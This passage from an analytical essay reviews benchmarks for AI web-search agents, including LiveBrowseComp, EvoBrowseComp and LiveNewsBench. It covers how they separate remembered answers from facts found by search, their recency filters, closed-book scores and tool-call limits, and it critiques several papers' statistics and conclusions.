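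After each run, the researchers list the facts on the route that the agent did not find and test the model on them with fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___?" Each fact i gets a value kᵢ of 1 if the agent found it or the model can supply it, and 0 otherwise. For a route of n facts:

knowledge sufficiency = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

The knowledge score is the share of questions for which the agent had enough knowledge. If one fact is missing, the product is 0. The researchers also accept a different route if another model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited.

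A second measure looks at what the agent did with that knowledge:

generation score = ½ × (refusal F1 + utilisation F1) × knowledge score

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2PR / (P + R). For refusals, precision (P) is the share of refusals that came when the agent lacked knowledge, and recall (R) is how often it refused when it lacked knowledge. For utilisation, precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct and backed by enough knowledge, and recall is the share of questions with enough knowledge that the agent answered correctly. Multiplying by the knowledge score stops an agent from scoring well by searching little and refusing everything.

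The researchers tested 25 models from 2025, allowing up to 40 tool calls per question. These are six of the results, in percent:

| Model | Knowledge score | Refusal F1 | Utilisation F1 | Generation score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 9.4 | 49.4 | 20.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 8.9 | 49.6 | 23.2 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 37.6 | 56.2 | 34.7 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 28.6 | 48.5 | 28.5 | 44.5 |
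| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 72.5 | 6.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 21.5 |
| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 54.5 | 54.0 | 19.5 | 20.0 | 13.5 |

No model answered more than 56% of the questions correctly, and several had the knowledge to answer far more than they did. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The gap between what Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the knowledge to answer and what it did answer is far too large to be chance.

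GPT-5 and Grok-4 have the same accuracy but behave very differently. The published scores are detailed enough to work out the approximate counts behind them:

| | GPT-5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with enough knowledge | 158 | 148 |
| Refusals | 3 | 49 |
| Correct answers | 101 | 101 |
| Wrong answers | 96 | 50 |
| Correct answers without enough knowledge | 13 | 17 |

The last row may include remembered answers as well as lucky guesses. The prompts test the individual links, such as the name of Kane's brother, and not the final answer. A model that can name Kane's father but can't identify the other family connections would count as lacking knowledge. The builders used only one Qwen3 model to filter out remembered answers, so other models may still be able to answer some of the questions from memory.

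The knowledge score also combines facts the agent found with facts the model already knew. Two agents could both score 75%, one by visiting nearly every page and the other by remembering most of the links. Reporting the two sources separately would show how much each agent relied on search, and the fill-in-the-blank results already contain enough information to separate them.

### Whether guessing and then checking is a fault

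WebDetective rewards agents for combining memory with search. Its search score is the knowledge score plus the share of questions that an agent answered correctly without knowing the whole route, provided it searched and took no more steps than the reference route. *Demystifying Deep Search* calls this legitimate reasoning.

The best argument for this view is that people research the same way. A librarian who recognises a likely answer and confirms it in a reliable source has done the job well, and starting from the lighthouse fire would only have taken longer. Prior knowledge also helps a searcher decide where to look when the answer is unknown. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) applies this idea in a search system that generates several hypotheses before choosing a direction, so that the first plausible one does not dominate the search.

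*LiveBrowseComp* treats the same habit as a confound. People need search agents most for facts that they don't know and the model hasn't memorized, and a high score from confirming remembered answers is weak evidence of how well an agent will find such facts. The researchers also want developers to reward discovery from evidence during training, because rewarding correct guesses could strengthen a habit that fails when the model has no good guess to start from.

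*LiveBrowseComp* makes the stronger argument about measurement. An agent can be right to use its memory and still earn a score that overstates its ability to search. WebDetective's extra credit has this problem too, because an agent that remembers the answer and makes one unnecessary search can qualify for it.

Liu and colleagues' case for training against the habit is weaker, because two of their examples show that the same approach can succeed or fail. The answer to one question was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. Kimi K2.6 proposed one US state after another, tested each against the clues and reached Idaho. GLM 5.1 settled on Uttarakhand in India, made the remaining clues fit and answered with a Himalayan bird. On the other question, GLM 5.1 settled on a candidate early, verified it and finished in 19 turns, while Kimi tried dozens of new ideas over 90 turns and failed.

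Both agents proposed their own candidates, and the results depended on how well they chose and tested those candidates. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, three models started with a wrong suggestion and lost no detectable accuracy, so a bad hypothesis does not necessarily make a search fail. Developers could therefore train agents to look for evidence against their guesses without discouraging guessing.

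## Benchmarks written from recent facts

Search logs often don't show whether an agent recalled an answer from training or found it by searching. Benchmark builders can avoid much of this problem by asking about facts that appeared after a model's training cutoff. They can check whether this worked with a closed-book test, in which the model answers without tools. If it still gets many questions right, either its training data covered more than the builders expected or the answers could be guessed.

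Three benchmarks from 2026 take this approach. People wrote the questions for LiveBrowseComp, while language models wrote those for EvoBrowseComp and LiveNewsBench.

### Finding facts that are new and obscure

Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* has at least one clue from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. *LiveBrowseComp* takes its starting facts from six continuously updated databases and scores the records to decide which to keep.

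| Source | Subject | Records that score well |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT | World news | Middling audience, fame and impact |
| TMDB | Film and television | Few votes, low popularity, no box-office revenue |
| RAWG | Video games | Few ratings, no average score from critics |
| CVE/NVD | Software vulnerabilities | High severity, one affected product, a known exploit |
| SportsDB | Sports matches | Finals, crowds above 50,000, sports other than football |
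| USGS | Earthquakes | Large magnitude, tsunami alerts, reports from people who felt them |

The researchers looked for obscure facts because recency alone gives limited protection against answers from memory. Developers keep updating models after the main training run, so a model can learn about a major event within days. Major events are also easier to guess, since they tend to involve famous people and institutions. For GDELT, the researchers had a language model rate news articles for audience, fame and impact. They cut 459,000 articles to about 1,000 by removing the highest-rated, which were global headlines, and the lowest-rated, which were mostly spam.

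For the sources in the last three rows of the table, the scoring does not favour obscure events and does little to exclude well-covered ones. A severe software vulnerability, a championship final and a magnitude 7 earthquake all attract more coverage than the average record in their databases, although most people will still never have heard of a particular vulnerability.

The argument for choosing 90 days is also doubtful. The researchers write that the window exceeds the usual lag in collecting training data, which seems to reverse the requirement. The window is safe only if it is shorter than the time since the model's training cutoff. If a developer stopped collecting data 60 days before the benchmark was built, the model could have learned facts from the first 30 days of the window. In practice, the window is often short enough. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page lists a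 training cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 28 May 2026, about four months later.

A final filter removed facts that might change during the 90 days, such as league standings and box-office totals.

### How people wrote and checked the questions

Each writer started from one database record and researched the subject on the web. The question for one record, *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026, was to name a film about diaspora directed by its lead actor. The other clues described its two production companies, one of which is named after a 1970s budgeting method. Writers had to make sure the answer did not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question's text.

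A separate team then checked every question in three ways. First, the researchers ran four models with search tools eight times each to find alternative answers, and the checkers tested every candidate against the clues. Second, three people tried to solve the question to test its difficulty, and the researchers dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. Third, the team checked recency by taking each page from the last 90 days that the solution relied on and looking for an older page with the same information. The researchers dropped the question if older pages could replace all the recent ones.

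This recency check does not guarantee that the answer is new. A question passes if just one recent page has no older substitute, and that page may support only one of the clues. One of the paper's sample questions starts from a vulnerability disclosed in 2026, then asks for the year of a similar flaw in an email marketing tool. The answer is 2020. A model could remember the older flaw or guess the year. Another sample asks for the name of a software product with a vulnerability. Even if the vulnerability was found recently, the product already existed.

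Memory can also help an agent with the older clues even when the answer is new. Suppose a question describes Ilse Varnholt, the fictional illustrator, and asks which museum opened an exhibition about her in February 2026. A model trained before then could name the museum only by a lucky guess. But an agent that remembers Varnholt can search for her name and "exhibition 2026", skipping the clues about the harbour town, the teacher and the ship's doctor. Its closed-book score on the question would be zero, even though memory had replaced most of the searching.

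The closed-book scores in *LiveBrowseComp* support the conclusion that models can rarely answer its questions from memory alone. The paper's own conclusion, that the questions leave "no memory shortcut", goes further than the scores support.

### EvoBrowseComp's three agents

*EvoBrowseComp*, which Wang and colleagues published on 11 June 2026, has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. It counts a fact as fresh if it dates from 1 January 2026 or later. The researchers first used DeepSeek-V3.2 with a search tool to collect about 50,000 people, organisations, products and events from recent news. They then ran the same model as three agents with different instructions:

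1. A synthesis agent starts from one of these names, searches the web and records a list of connected facts. Its instructions require at least half of them to be fresh.
2. A filtering agent checks the fresh facts against independent sources. It judges the older facts from its own knowledge and rejects those that are too well known.
3. The synthesis agent writes a question whose answer rests on a fresh fact, then makes the clues vaguer, for instance by replacing exact dates.
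4. A guidance agent converts the question into a graph, looks for flaws and suggests how to make the question harder.

The agents repeat this cycle at least five times. Wang and colleagues would have preferred to use only fresh facts, but the web has too few to support such complex questions.

The popularity filter is fairly weak. Its prompt specifies one label for the whole list of older facts, which is "popular" only if most of them are widely known, so a famous fact can pass when it is listed with obscure ones. Because the filter relies on one model, it may also keep facts that other models can recall reliably.

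The graph gives more precise control over the structure of a question. Each node is a set of things or attributes, and three operations connect the nodes:

- Projection, πᵣ(A), follows a relation r from A, such as from a teacher to that teacher's pupils.
- Intersection, A ∩ B, keeps only what belongs to both sets.
- Complement, Ā, keeps everything outside A.

A shortened version of the exhibition question would look like this:

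illustrator = π_pupil(Pavel Dront) ∩ π_author(moss books)

museum = π_exhibition in 2026(illustrator)

If the question also mentioned that the museum occupies a former lighthouse, a solver might identify the museum from that clue and never need the illustrator. The graph would then have a path to the answer that bypasses the illustrator's node. A clue that connects to nothing else appears as an isolated node. A standard graph program finds both flaws, and the agents keep revising until neither remains and the graph has at least five edges.

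### What the quality checks covered

Wang and colleagues then ran six models with search tools on each question, three times per model. They discarded a question if all six models solved it, or if more than 80% of the 18 attempts gave the same wrong answer, since that answer might also be valid. Because the models could search, this filter did not directly remove questions that a model could answer from memory.

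Two members of the team also examined 400 of the finished questions, chosen at random. The listed facts were all correct for 94.2% of the questions, and 90.8% were unambiguous and consistent with those facts. The answer followed from the facts every time. 87.8% of the questions passed all the checks. At that rate, roughly 100 of the 800 questions would have some flaw.

None of these checks tested whether the fresh facts were really new. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified them as new, without the search for older pages used in LiveBrowseComp. If it misclassified an old fact, a question could rest entirely on facts that other models had already learned.

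Building the set took about 40,000 GPU hours (50 per finished question), 57,000 searches and 64,000 page visits. At an assumed $1 per GPU hour, the computing alone would cost $40,000.

### Questions from the news

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) built a much cheaper pipeline for *LiveNewsBench*. They estimate that the first release, with more than 1,100 questions, cost $700.

The pipeline starts with events listed in Wikipedia's Current Events archive. For each event, it gathers articles published between three days before the event and eleven days after it, drawing on about 100 approved news outlets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reads the articles, about five per event, and writes a question and answer that require information from more than one of them. The model then answers the question again from the articles, and the pipeline keeps the question only if the two answers match. GPT-5.1 also checks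 each question against a reworded version of the writing guidelines.

The test set has 340 questions about events in November and December 2025. One of the researchers reviewed questions until 200 had passed, rejecting about 15%. An outside researcher who reviewed 100 of the same questions rejected 19% and agreed with the first reviewer on 92%. Questions about earlier events form separate sets for training and tuning search agents.

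LiveNewsBench's questions are recent but not obscure, because Wikipedia's archive lists events of worldwide importance. One question asks which US agency struck a Venezuelan dock that smugglers allegedly used. Many leading models, including GPT-5.2, correctly answered the CIA without searching. They had not been trained on news of the strike, but they could infer the answer from the CIA's long history of covert operations abroad.

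GPT-5.1 had guidelines to reject questions like this, but it only judged whether someone could guess the answer. A closed-book attempt would have been a more direct check. The instructions also excluded questions answerable from knowledge available before April 2025, but that cutoff was about seven months before the first test events, so this rule did not exclude questions that a model could answer from summer 2025 news.

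### How well models do without tools

| Benchmark | Recent facts from | Models | Closed-book score | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBrowseComp | 90 days before construction | 11 | Below 2% | Four attempts per question |
| EvoBrowseComp, English | 1 January 2026 onwards | 12 | 0.0–9.0% | Average of three runs |
| EvoBrowseComp, Chinese | 1 January 2026 onwards | 12 | 1.2–14.0% | Average of three runs |
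| LiveNewsBench | November–December 2025 | 9 | 3.5–21.5% | 200 reviewed questions |

LiveBrowseComp's closed-book result is impressive because the prompt encouraged models to guess. The paper compares it with pass@4 scores on BrowseComp-Plus, so it is probably a pass@4 score too. If so, no model answered more than six of the 335 questions correctly, with four attempts at each.

The difference in scores between LiveBrowseComp and EvoBrowseComp depends partly on which models each paper tested. Both tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, which scored between 0.0% and 1.1% in English and between 1.6% and 3.5% in Chinese on EvoBrowseComp, not far from their results on LiveBrowseComp. EvoBrowseComp also tested Claude Opus models, which scored comparatively well, but LiveBrowseComp did not.

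Some of the low EvoBrowseComp scores may also reflect refusals to guess about 2026, which Wang and colleagues do not report separately.

On LiveNewsBench, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 14.0% closed-book. OpenAI released that model in April 2025, so it cannot have learned about the benchmark's events, which happened in November and December. Unless some answers were older than the events, those 14 points came from inference and luck, so a model can score well above zero closed-book without knowing about the events. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, at 21.5%, and may simply be better at inferring what probably happened.

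### Why some models still answer EvoBrowseComp questions

The introduction to *EvoBrowseComp* reports accuracy below 11% without tools, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14.0% in Chinese and averaged 11.5% across the two languages. No other model scored above 10.3% in either language, so the claim would be correct without Opus 4.8. Anthropic released that model two weeks before the paper appeared, and the researchers may have added it late without updating the sentence.

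Opus 4.8's training data extends into January 2026, so it could include some of the fresh facts. This probably explains little of its score, because the other models near the top could not have had the same advantage. These are the four highest scorers in both languages:

| Model | English | Chinese | Latest possible training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.0% | 14.0% | January 2026 |
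| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.3% | 10.3% | December 2025, when DeepSeek released it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.0% | 8.8% | August 2025 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.5% | 7.0% | July 2025, when Alibaba released it |

The date for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.6 by 3.0 points in English and 5.2 in Chinese, so the extra months of data contributed at most roughly that much. Better guessing or broader knowledge of older facts could also explain these gaps, and the English one is small enough to be due to chance.

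Older facts are a more likely cause. Up to half of the facts behind a question can date from before 2026, and a newer fact can be about someone or something already well known. For example, if a government appoints a well-known economist as finance minister in February 2026, a model may already know about the economist. It can then identify them from the older clues, just as it might on BrowseComp.

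Some answers may also be easy to guess, because the instructions allow dates, numbers and the winners of rankings, and some of these have few plausible values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their grading cannot distinguish a lucky guess from sound reasoning. Eleven of the twelve models scored higher in Chinese than in English, so the Chinese questions may have answers that are easier to guess or may rely more on familiar facts.

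DeepSeek-V3.2 may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. It scored far higher than its newer relative DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 0.8% and 3.5%. On LiveBrowseComp, where people wrote the questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 2%. A model may tend to guess the kinds of answers it would choose when writing questions. This explanation fits these scores, but nobody has tested it, and it would not account for the Claude results.

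Four Qwen3.5 models with 27 to 397 billion parameters scored between 0.8% and 2.9% in English, with no clear trend by size. Larger models usually recall more on questions about older facts, so this is good evidence that most EvoBrowseComp questions need something the models have not learned.

The researchers could test these explanations by sorting the questions by the dates of their facts and answers. If the January overlap matters, Opus 4.8 should beat Opus 4.6 mainly on questions whose fresh facts all date from January. If old names matter, both models should do better on questions whose answers existed before 2026. The pipeline already records a source for every fact, so most of the information needed for this test is available.

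### How quickly recent facts grow old

A recent-facts benchmark becomes outdated as developers train new models on later data. Claude Opus 4.8 came out less than four months after the LiveNewsBench paper, and its training data already covered the whole test period. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, has a cutoff of May 2026. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four current Claude models. Their training data could therefore include nearly all the recent facts behind the three original question sets. It could also include some of the questions and answers, since the builders of all three benchmarks published their data.

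A model's knowledge becomes less reliable in the months before its cutoff, however. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, but February 2025 as the date up to which its knowledge is most reliable. When training data is collected, little has often been published online about the last few months before the cutoff, and models recall rarely mentioned facts less well. I therefore expect models to answer questions about LiveNewsBench's headlines from memory sooner than questions about LiveBrowseComp's obscure films.

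Updating a benchmark's answers without changing its questions does not stop models from answering without searching. FreshQA, an older benchmark, has a fixed list of questions whose answers are updated when the facts change. When Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on its latest version without internet access, the models scored between 55.3% and 74.3%. Some of the questions have stable answers, but the models still scored 34.4–47.4% on those whose answers change fastest. Many of these answers change slowly or predictably enough that a model's older information is still correct.

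The three newer benchmarks have different plans for replacing questions. Zhang and colleagues promise a new LiveNewsBench release every quarter, with a human-reviewed test set for at least two years if there is enough interest. The version presented at ICML 2026 still describes regular updates but gives no new scores.

Releasing a new test set every quarter roughly keeps pace with current models. Each set covers the previous two months, so its oldest facts are about five months old when the next set is due. A model released at that point, with the same four-month gap between cutoff and release as Opus 4.8, would have training data covering about half of the test period.

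EvoBrowseComp's yearly schedule is too slow by the same measure. Its facts date from before mid-June 2026, so a model released that October with a training cutoff four months earlier could have seen almost all of them, eight months before the next edition. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that they can refresh the questions continuously at minimal cost, but later say that cost and the scarcity of fresh facts limit updates to once a year.

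The plan is to test the strongest available models without tools at each update and remove the questions most of them answer correctly. Questions that only one or two models can answer would remain.

*LiveBrowseComp* sets no schedule for new questions. Archived copies of the benchmark let others repeat the tests. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark is expensive to expand because people write and check the questions.

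### Comparing scores across editions

Replacing the questions keeps a benchmark current but makes its scores harder to compare. If one model scores 40% on the 2026 edition and a newer one scores 46% on the 2027 edition, the newer model may search better or may have had easier questions. Scores on small editions also vary more by chance. With 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of five to six points. RealTimeQA, an earlier benchmark built from news quizzes, adds only about ten questions per release, far too few to rank similar models.

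Researchers can compare scores across two editions by running the same model on both. If an older model scores 40% on the earlier edition and a newer model scores 46% on the 2027 edition, the newer model appears to lead by 6 points. But if the older model scores only 34% on the 2027 questions, the lead on that edition is 12 points. The older model's drop could mean that the new questions are harder to search for, that the model remembers less that is relevant to them, or both.

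This method works only while the older model remains available. Anthropic guarantees access to Claude Opus 4.8 until 28 May 2027, shortly before the next edition of EvoBrowseComp would be due. Models with downloadable weights are a safer choice, since researchers can keep their own copies.

Archived editions are still useful when their facts are no longer recent. Models initially scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp in closed-book tests, so researchers could repeat the test on each new generation of models to measure how quickly obscure facts enter the models' memory. They would need to use the same prompt and number of attempts each time, and check separately for leaked copies of the questions.

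## Comparing scores on old and new facts

The 11 models tested with search tools in *LiveBrowseComp* averaged 64% on BrowseComp and 36% on the paper's own questions about recent facts. Memory may account for much of that gap, because models can rarely answer the recent questions without searching. But the recent questions might also be harder, or fewer web pages might answer them. A fair comparison needs old and new questions that are otherwise similar.

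### Wikidata changes from 2021 and 2025

*LiveSearchBench* comes closest to this because it used the same procedure for both periods. It compared copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from September and December 2021 and kept the facts that editors added or changed in between. It did the same with copies from May and August 2025.

They generated 300 questions from each set of changes. The 150 simplest ask for a single fact, such as the country hosting a conference. Another 100 ask for the one person or thing that fits several facts. The hardest 50 are like these, but make one of the facts vaguer and add another step. A database query confirmed that each question had exactly one answer.

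The researchers tested four small models whose training ended before the 2025 changes. Each model answered directly and then with up to three retrieved passages. The scores below are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the answer key.

| Model | Direct, 2021 | Direct, 2025 | With retrieval, 2021 | With retrieval, 2025 | Gain, 2021 | Gain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 17.0 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
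| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.7 | 2.8 | 36.3 | 16.1 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 6.1 | 40.3 | 22.4 | 24.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9 | 7.0 | 52.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 | 19.6 |

The paper describes retrieval's advantage as substantially larger for the 2025 questions, which is true only in relative terms. Retrieval multiplied Qwen2.5-14B's score by 2.5 on the 2021 questions and by 3.8 on the 2025 questions, but the gain fell from 31.9 points to 19.6. The ratio grew because the score without retrieval had fallen close to zero.

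The loss of remembered answers cannot by itself explain the smaller gain from retrieval. Qwen2.5-14B's direct score fell by 13.9 points, so if nothing else had changed, its score with retrieval would have fallen by at most that much. It fell by 26.2 points. Either memory had also helped the model use the passages, or the newer facts were harder to find.

Scores on the single-fact questions suggest that the newer facts were harder to find. On the 2021 questions, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained to search scored 73.3% on those with a single fact and 61.0% on those with several clues. On the 2025 questions, it scored 29.3% and 38.0%. *LiveSearchBench* attributes this reversal to rare or newly created entries that search indexes barely cover. Extra clues can make such entries easier to find because they give the search engine more to match.

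The two batches may differ in obscurity as well as age. Editors add old facts to Wikidata too, and as the database fills up, the facts still missing from it are probably more obscure. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gap may come from chance differences in difficulty.

Relative gains can mislead in other studies too. *HiFi-RAG* (2025), a paper about a retrieval system, reports that the gap between answering with and without retrieval widened from 16.3% on an older question set to 44.16% on facts from after February 2025. The 44.16% is a rise from 0.2022 to 0.2915 in a score that measures word overlap with a reference answer. A better prompt had already raised the score to 0.2766, apparently without any search, so most of the improvement may have little to do with finding new facts.

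### How far scores fall from BrowseComp to LiveBrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* makes the comparison with much stronger models and much harder questions. These are the models' avg@4 scores with search tools:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 | 60% |
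| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 | 50% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 | 46% |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 | 48% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 | 73% |

The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its table range from 13.8 to 35.8, with an average of 28.6. The drops for both DeepSeek models are below the stated range.

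Some of the BrowseComp scores may come from other tests. The paper describes one shared set-up for all models, but four of the scores match published developer figures to the decimal. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on that model, lists the same 51.4% for DeepSeek v3.2 and 60.6% for Kimi K2.5, and both models' scores on the Chinese benchmark BrowseComp-ZH also match. NVIDIA's *z-ai / glm5.1* page lists the same 68.0% for GLM 5.1, and Seed 2.0's 77.3% equals its developer's figure. Four matches are less likely than one to be chance, and they suggest that the researchers copied some scores instead of rerunning the models.

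These four include the largest and the smallest drop in the table. *AgentSwing* (2026), a study of how agents manage long searches, measured only 43.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, which would make the model's drop about 6 points. The difference from the table looks smaller for GLM 5.1. Liu and Zhu measured 64.0% on another sample of 200 questions on the live web, which would make its drop about 30 points.

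Leaving out all four models barely changes the average drop, which is 28.6 points, but narrows the range to 23.1–32.4 points. The typical drop of nearly 30 points is therefore a much more reliable finding than the differences between models.

### Whether the rankings change

*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that rankings on static benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on recent facts. Its main evidence is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated:

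ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH.

Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives 0.77 and 0.87. DeepSeek v3.2, which rises from eleventh place to sixth, contributes half of the sum of squared rank differences in the first comparison. Without it, the correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp is 0.92, higher than the 0.86 between the two static benchmarks. The conclusion therefore depends on one model, whose BrowseComp score may come from a different set-up.

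Eleven models are also too few to distinguish these correlations. A measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.3 to above 0.9.

Four of the top five models on BrowseComp are also in the top five on LiveBrowseComp, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaces GLM 5.1. GLM 5.1 was fourth overall on BrowseComp and first among the open models, so the fall from first place that the paper highlights applies only to the ranking of open models.

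The researchers also argue that memory exaggerates the differences between models, because the open models' scores are closer together on recent facts. Across all 11 models, the gap between the best and worst scores narrows from 25.9 points on BrowseComp to 15.2 on LiveBrowseComp, but the ratio of best to worst rises slightly, from 1.50 to 1.54.

### Whether models that remember more lose more

If remembered answers caused the drop, models with higher closed-book scores should lose more points, other things being equal. Six models have both a closed-book score from BrowseComp-Plus and a measured drop between the two benchmarks.

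| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 30.1 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.3, and it falls to 0.1 without MiniMax M2.5. With six models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance.

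MiniMax is the most useful comparison because its closed-book score was 22 points above the others' average, but its score with tools fell by only 2.7 points more than theirs. It therefore didn't simply lose the points it had gained by answering from memory.

Memory may still have played a large role. MiniMax might have found many of its remembered answers by searching anyway, in which case its closed-book score would be a poor guide to how far its score would fall on new facts. MiniMax also kept the smallest share of its BrowseComp score, as the memory explanation predicts. Closed-book scores also leave out any help from remembered intermediate steps. Still, the published figures do not support the paper's suggestion that the models with the most inflated scores fell furthest.

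### EvoBrowseComp and the limit on tool calls

In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang and colleagues compare three models' scores on their own recent questions with the BrowseComp scores that the developers published.

| Model | BrowseComp | EvoBrowseComp, English | Drop | BrowseComp-ZH | EvoBrowseComp, Chinese | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 23.0% | 28.4 | 65.0% | 30.5% | 34.5 |
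| GLM-5 | 62.0% | 39.2% | 22.8 | 72.7% | 30.5% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.0% | 42.0% | 27.0 | 70.3% | 34.5% | 35.8 |

The English drops are close to those on LiveBrowseComp. The Chinese drops are larger, but the new Chinese questions are also more complex. They average 162 tokens and eight nodes, compared with 74 tokens and fewer than seven nodes in BrowseComp-ZH. The new English questions differ much less from BrowseComp in length and structure.

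EvoBrowseComp's difficulty filter used stronger models than BrowseComp's did. Current models would therefore score lower on EvoBrowseComp even if they could answer neither benchmark's questions from memory, because the filter had already removed the questions that are easiest for them.

The strictest difference is the limit of 40 tool calls per question. On the live-web sample of BrowseComp, Liu and Zhu found that GLM 5.1 made about 65 calls per question and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 81. Under EvoBrowseComp's limit, many such searches would end early. Wang and colleagues noticed this when DeepSeek's V4 models scored below the older V3.2, so they tested V4-Flash at three levels of reasoning effort:

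| Model and setting | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy | English questions over the limit | Chinese questions over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 27.2% | 20.0% | 51.8% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, high | 34.5% | 24.8% | 38.8% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum | 16.5% | 10.8% | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.8% | 36.8% | 26.2% | 25.2% |

Lowering the effort setting from maximum to high more than doubled V4-Flash's score, with the same weights and the same questions. If every search over the limit failed, the model at maximum effort correctly answered 67% of the English questions it finished within the limit, compared with 61% for Opus 4.6. Its 16.5% score therefore mostly reflects the limit. The comparison doesn't show that V4-Flash is better at searching than Opus 4.6, because the questions it finished were probably easier.

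The limit may also explain why the two recent-facts benchmarks rank models differently. Of the four models tested on both, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on LiveBrowseComp, which allowed 250 steps, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5. On EvoBrowseComp's English questions the order is reversed, from GLM-5 at 39.2% to DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 16.5%. Because two new benchmarks can rank the same models so differently, a change in ranking between an old and a new benchmark is weak evidence about memory.

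Changing the test set-up can move a model's score on the same questions by as much as the drop from old to new facts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested GLM-5.0 on BrowseComp with three ways of handling a long search history and got 44.6%, 54.2% and 60.0%. GLM-5.0's developers reported 62.0%, or 75.9% when the agent discarded old material as its context filled up. The highest and lowest of these scores are 31 points apart.

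*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) shows why history handling matters. More than 20% of the BrowseComp test cases exceeded the model's context limit, and managing the context raised its score from 51.4% to 67.6%. *LiveBrowseComp* avoids part of this problem by using no context management on either benchmark. But its agents took more turns on the recent questions, so they may have hit the limits more often there. The paper doesn't report how often they did.

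Closed-book scores, measured without tools, also affect how EvoBrowseComp's leading models compare. Claude Opus 4.8 leads the English questions with 46.2%, ahead of Opus 4.6, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-5. Subtracting each model's closed-book score leaves gains of 37.2, 38.8, 39.1 and 38.1 points, respectively. These gains are nearly equal, and nearly all of Opus 4.8's lead comes from questions it could answer without searching.

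### Whether new facts are harder to find

LiveBrowseComp uses obscure facts, which helps keep the answers out of models' memory but also leaves agents fewer pages to find. An obscure recent event may be described on only one page, while a fact from 2005 has had twenty years to spread to biographies, archives and lists.

Failing to find evidence is already the main cause of errors on BrowseComp. In Liu and Zhu's live-web test, the four agents made 68% to 88% of their errors on questions for which they never gathered enough evidence. If recent facts have fewer supporting pages, agents should fail this way more often on questions about them, regardless of what the model remembers.

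LiveBrowseComp's results by subject only partly fit this explanation. The 11 models averaged 47% on sports questions, which came mainly from finals and other well-attended matches, and 36% on films, which the builders chose for their obscurity. But the models averaged 29% on science and technology, where the source records include severe software vulnerabilities that security databases document in detail. The paper doesn't say how many questions each category contains, so some of these averages may be based on only a few.

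Scores also vary by subject, so if one set has more questions about software vulnerabilities and the other has more about history and politics, their average scores will differ even when memory has no effect.

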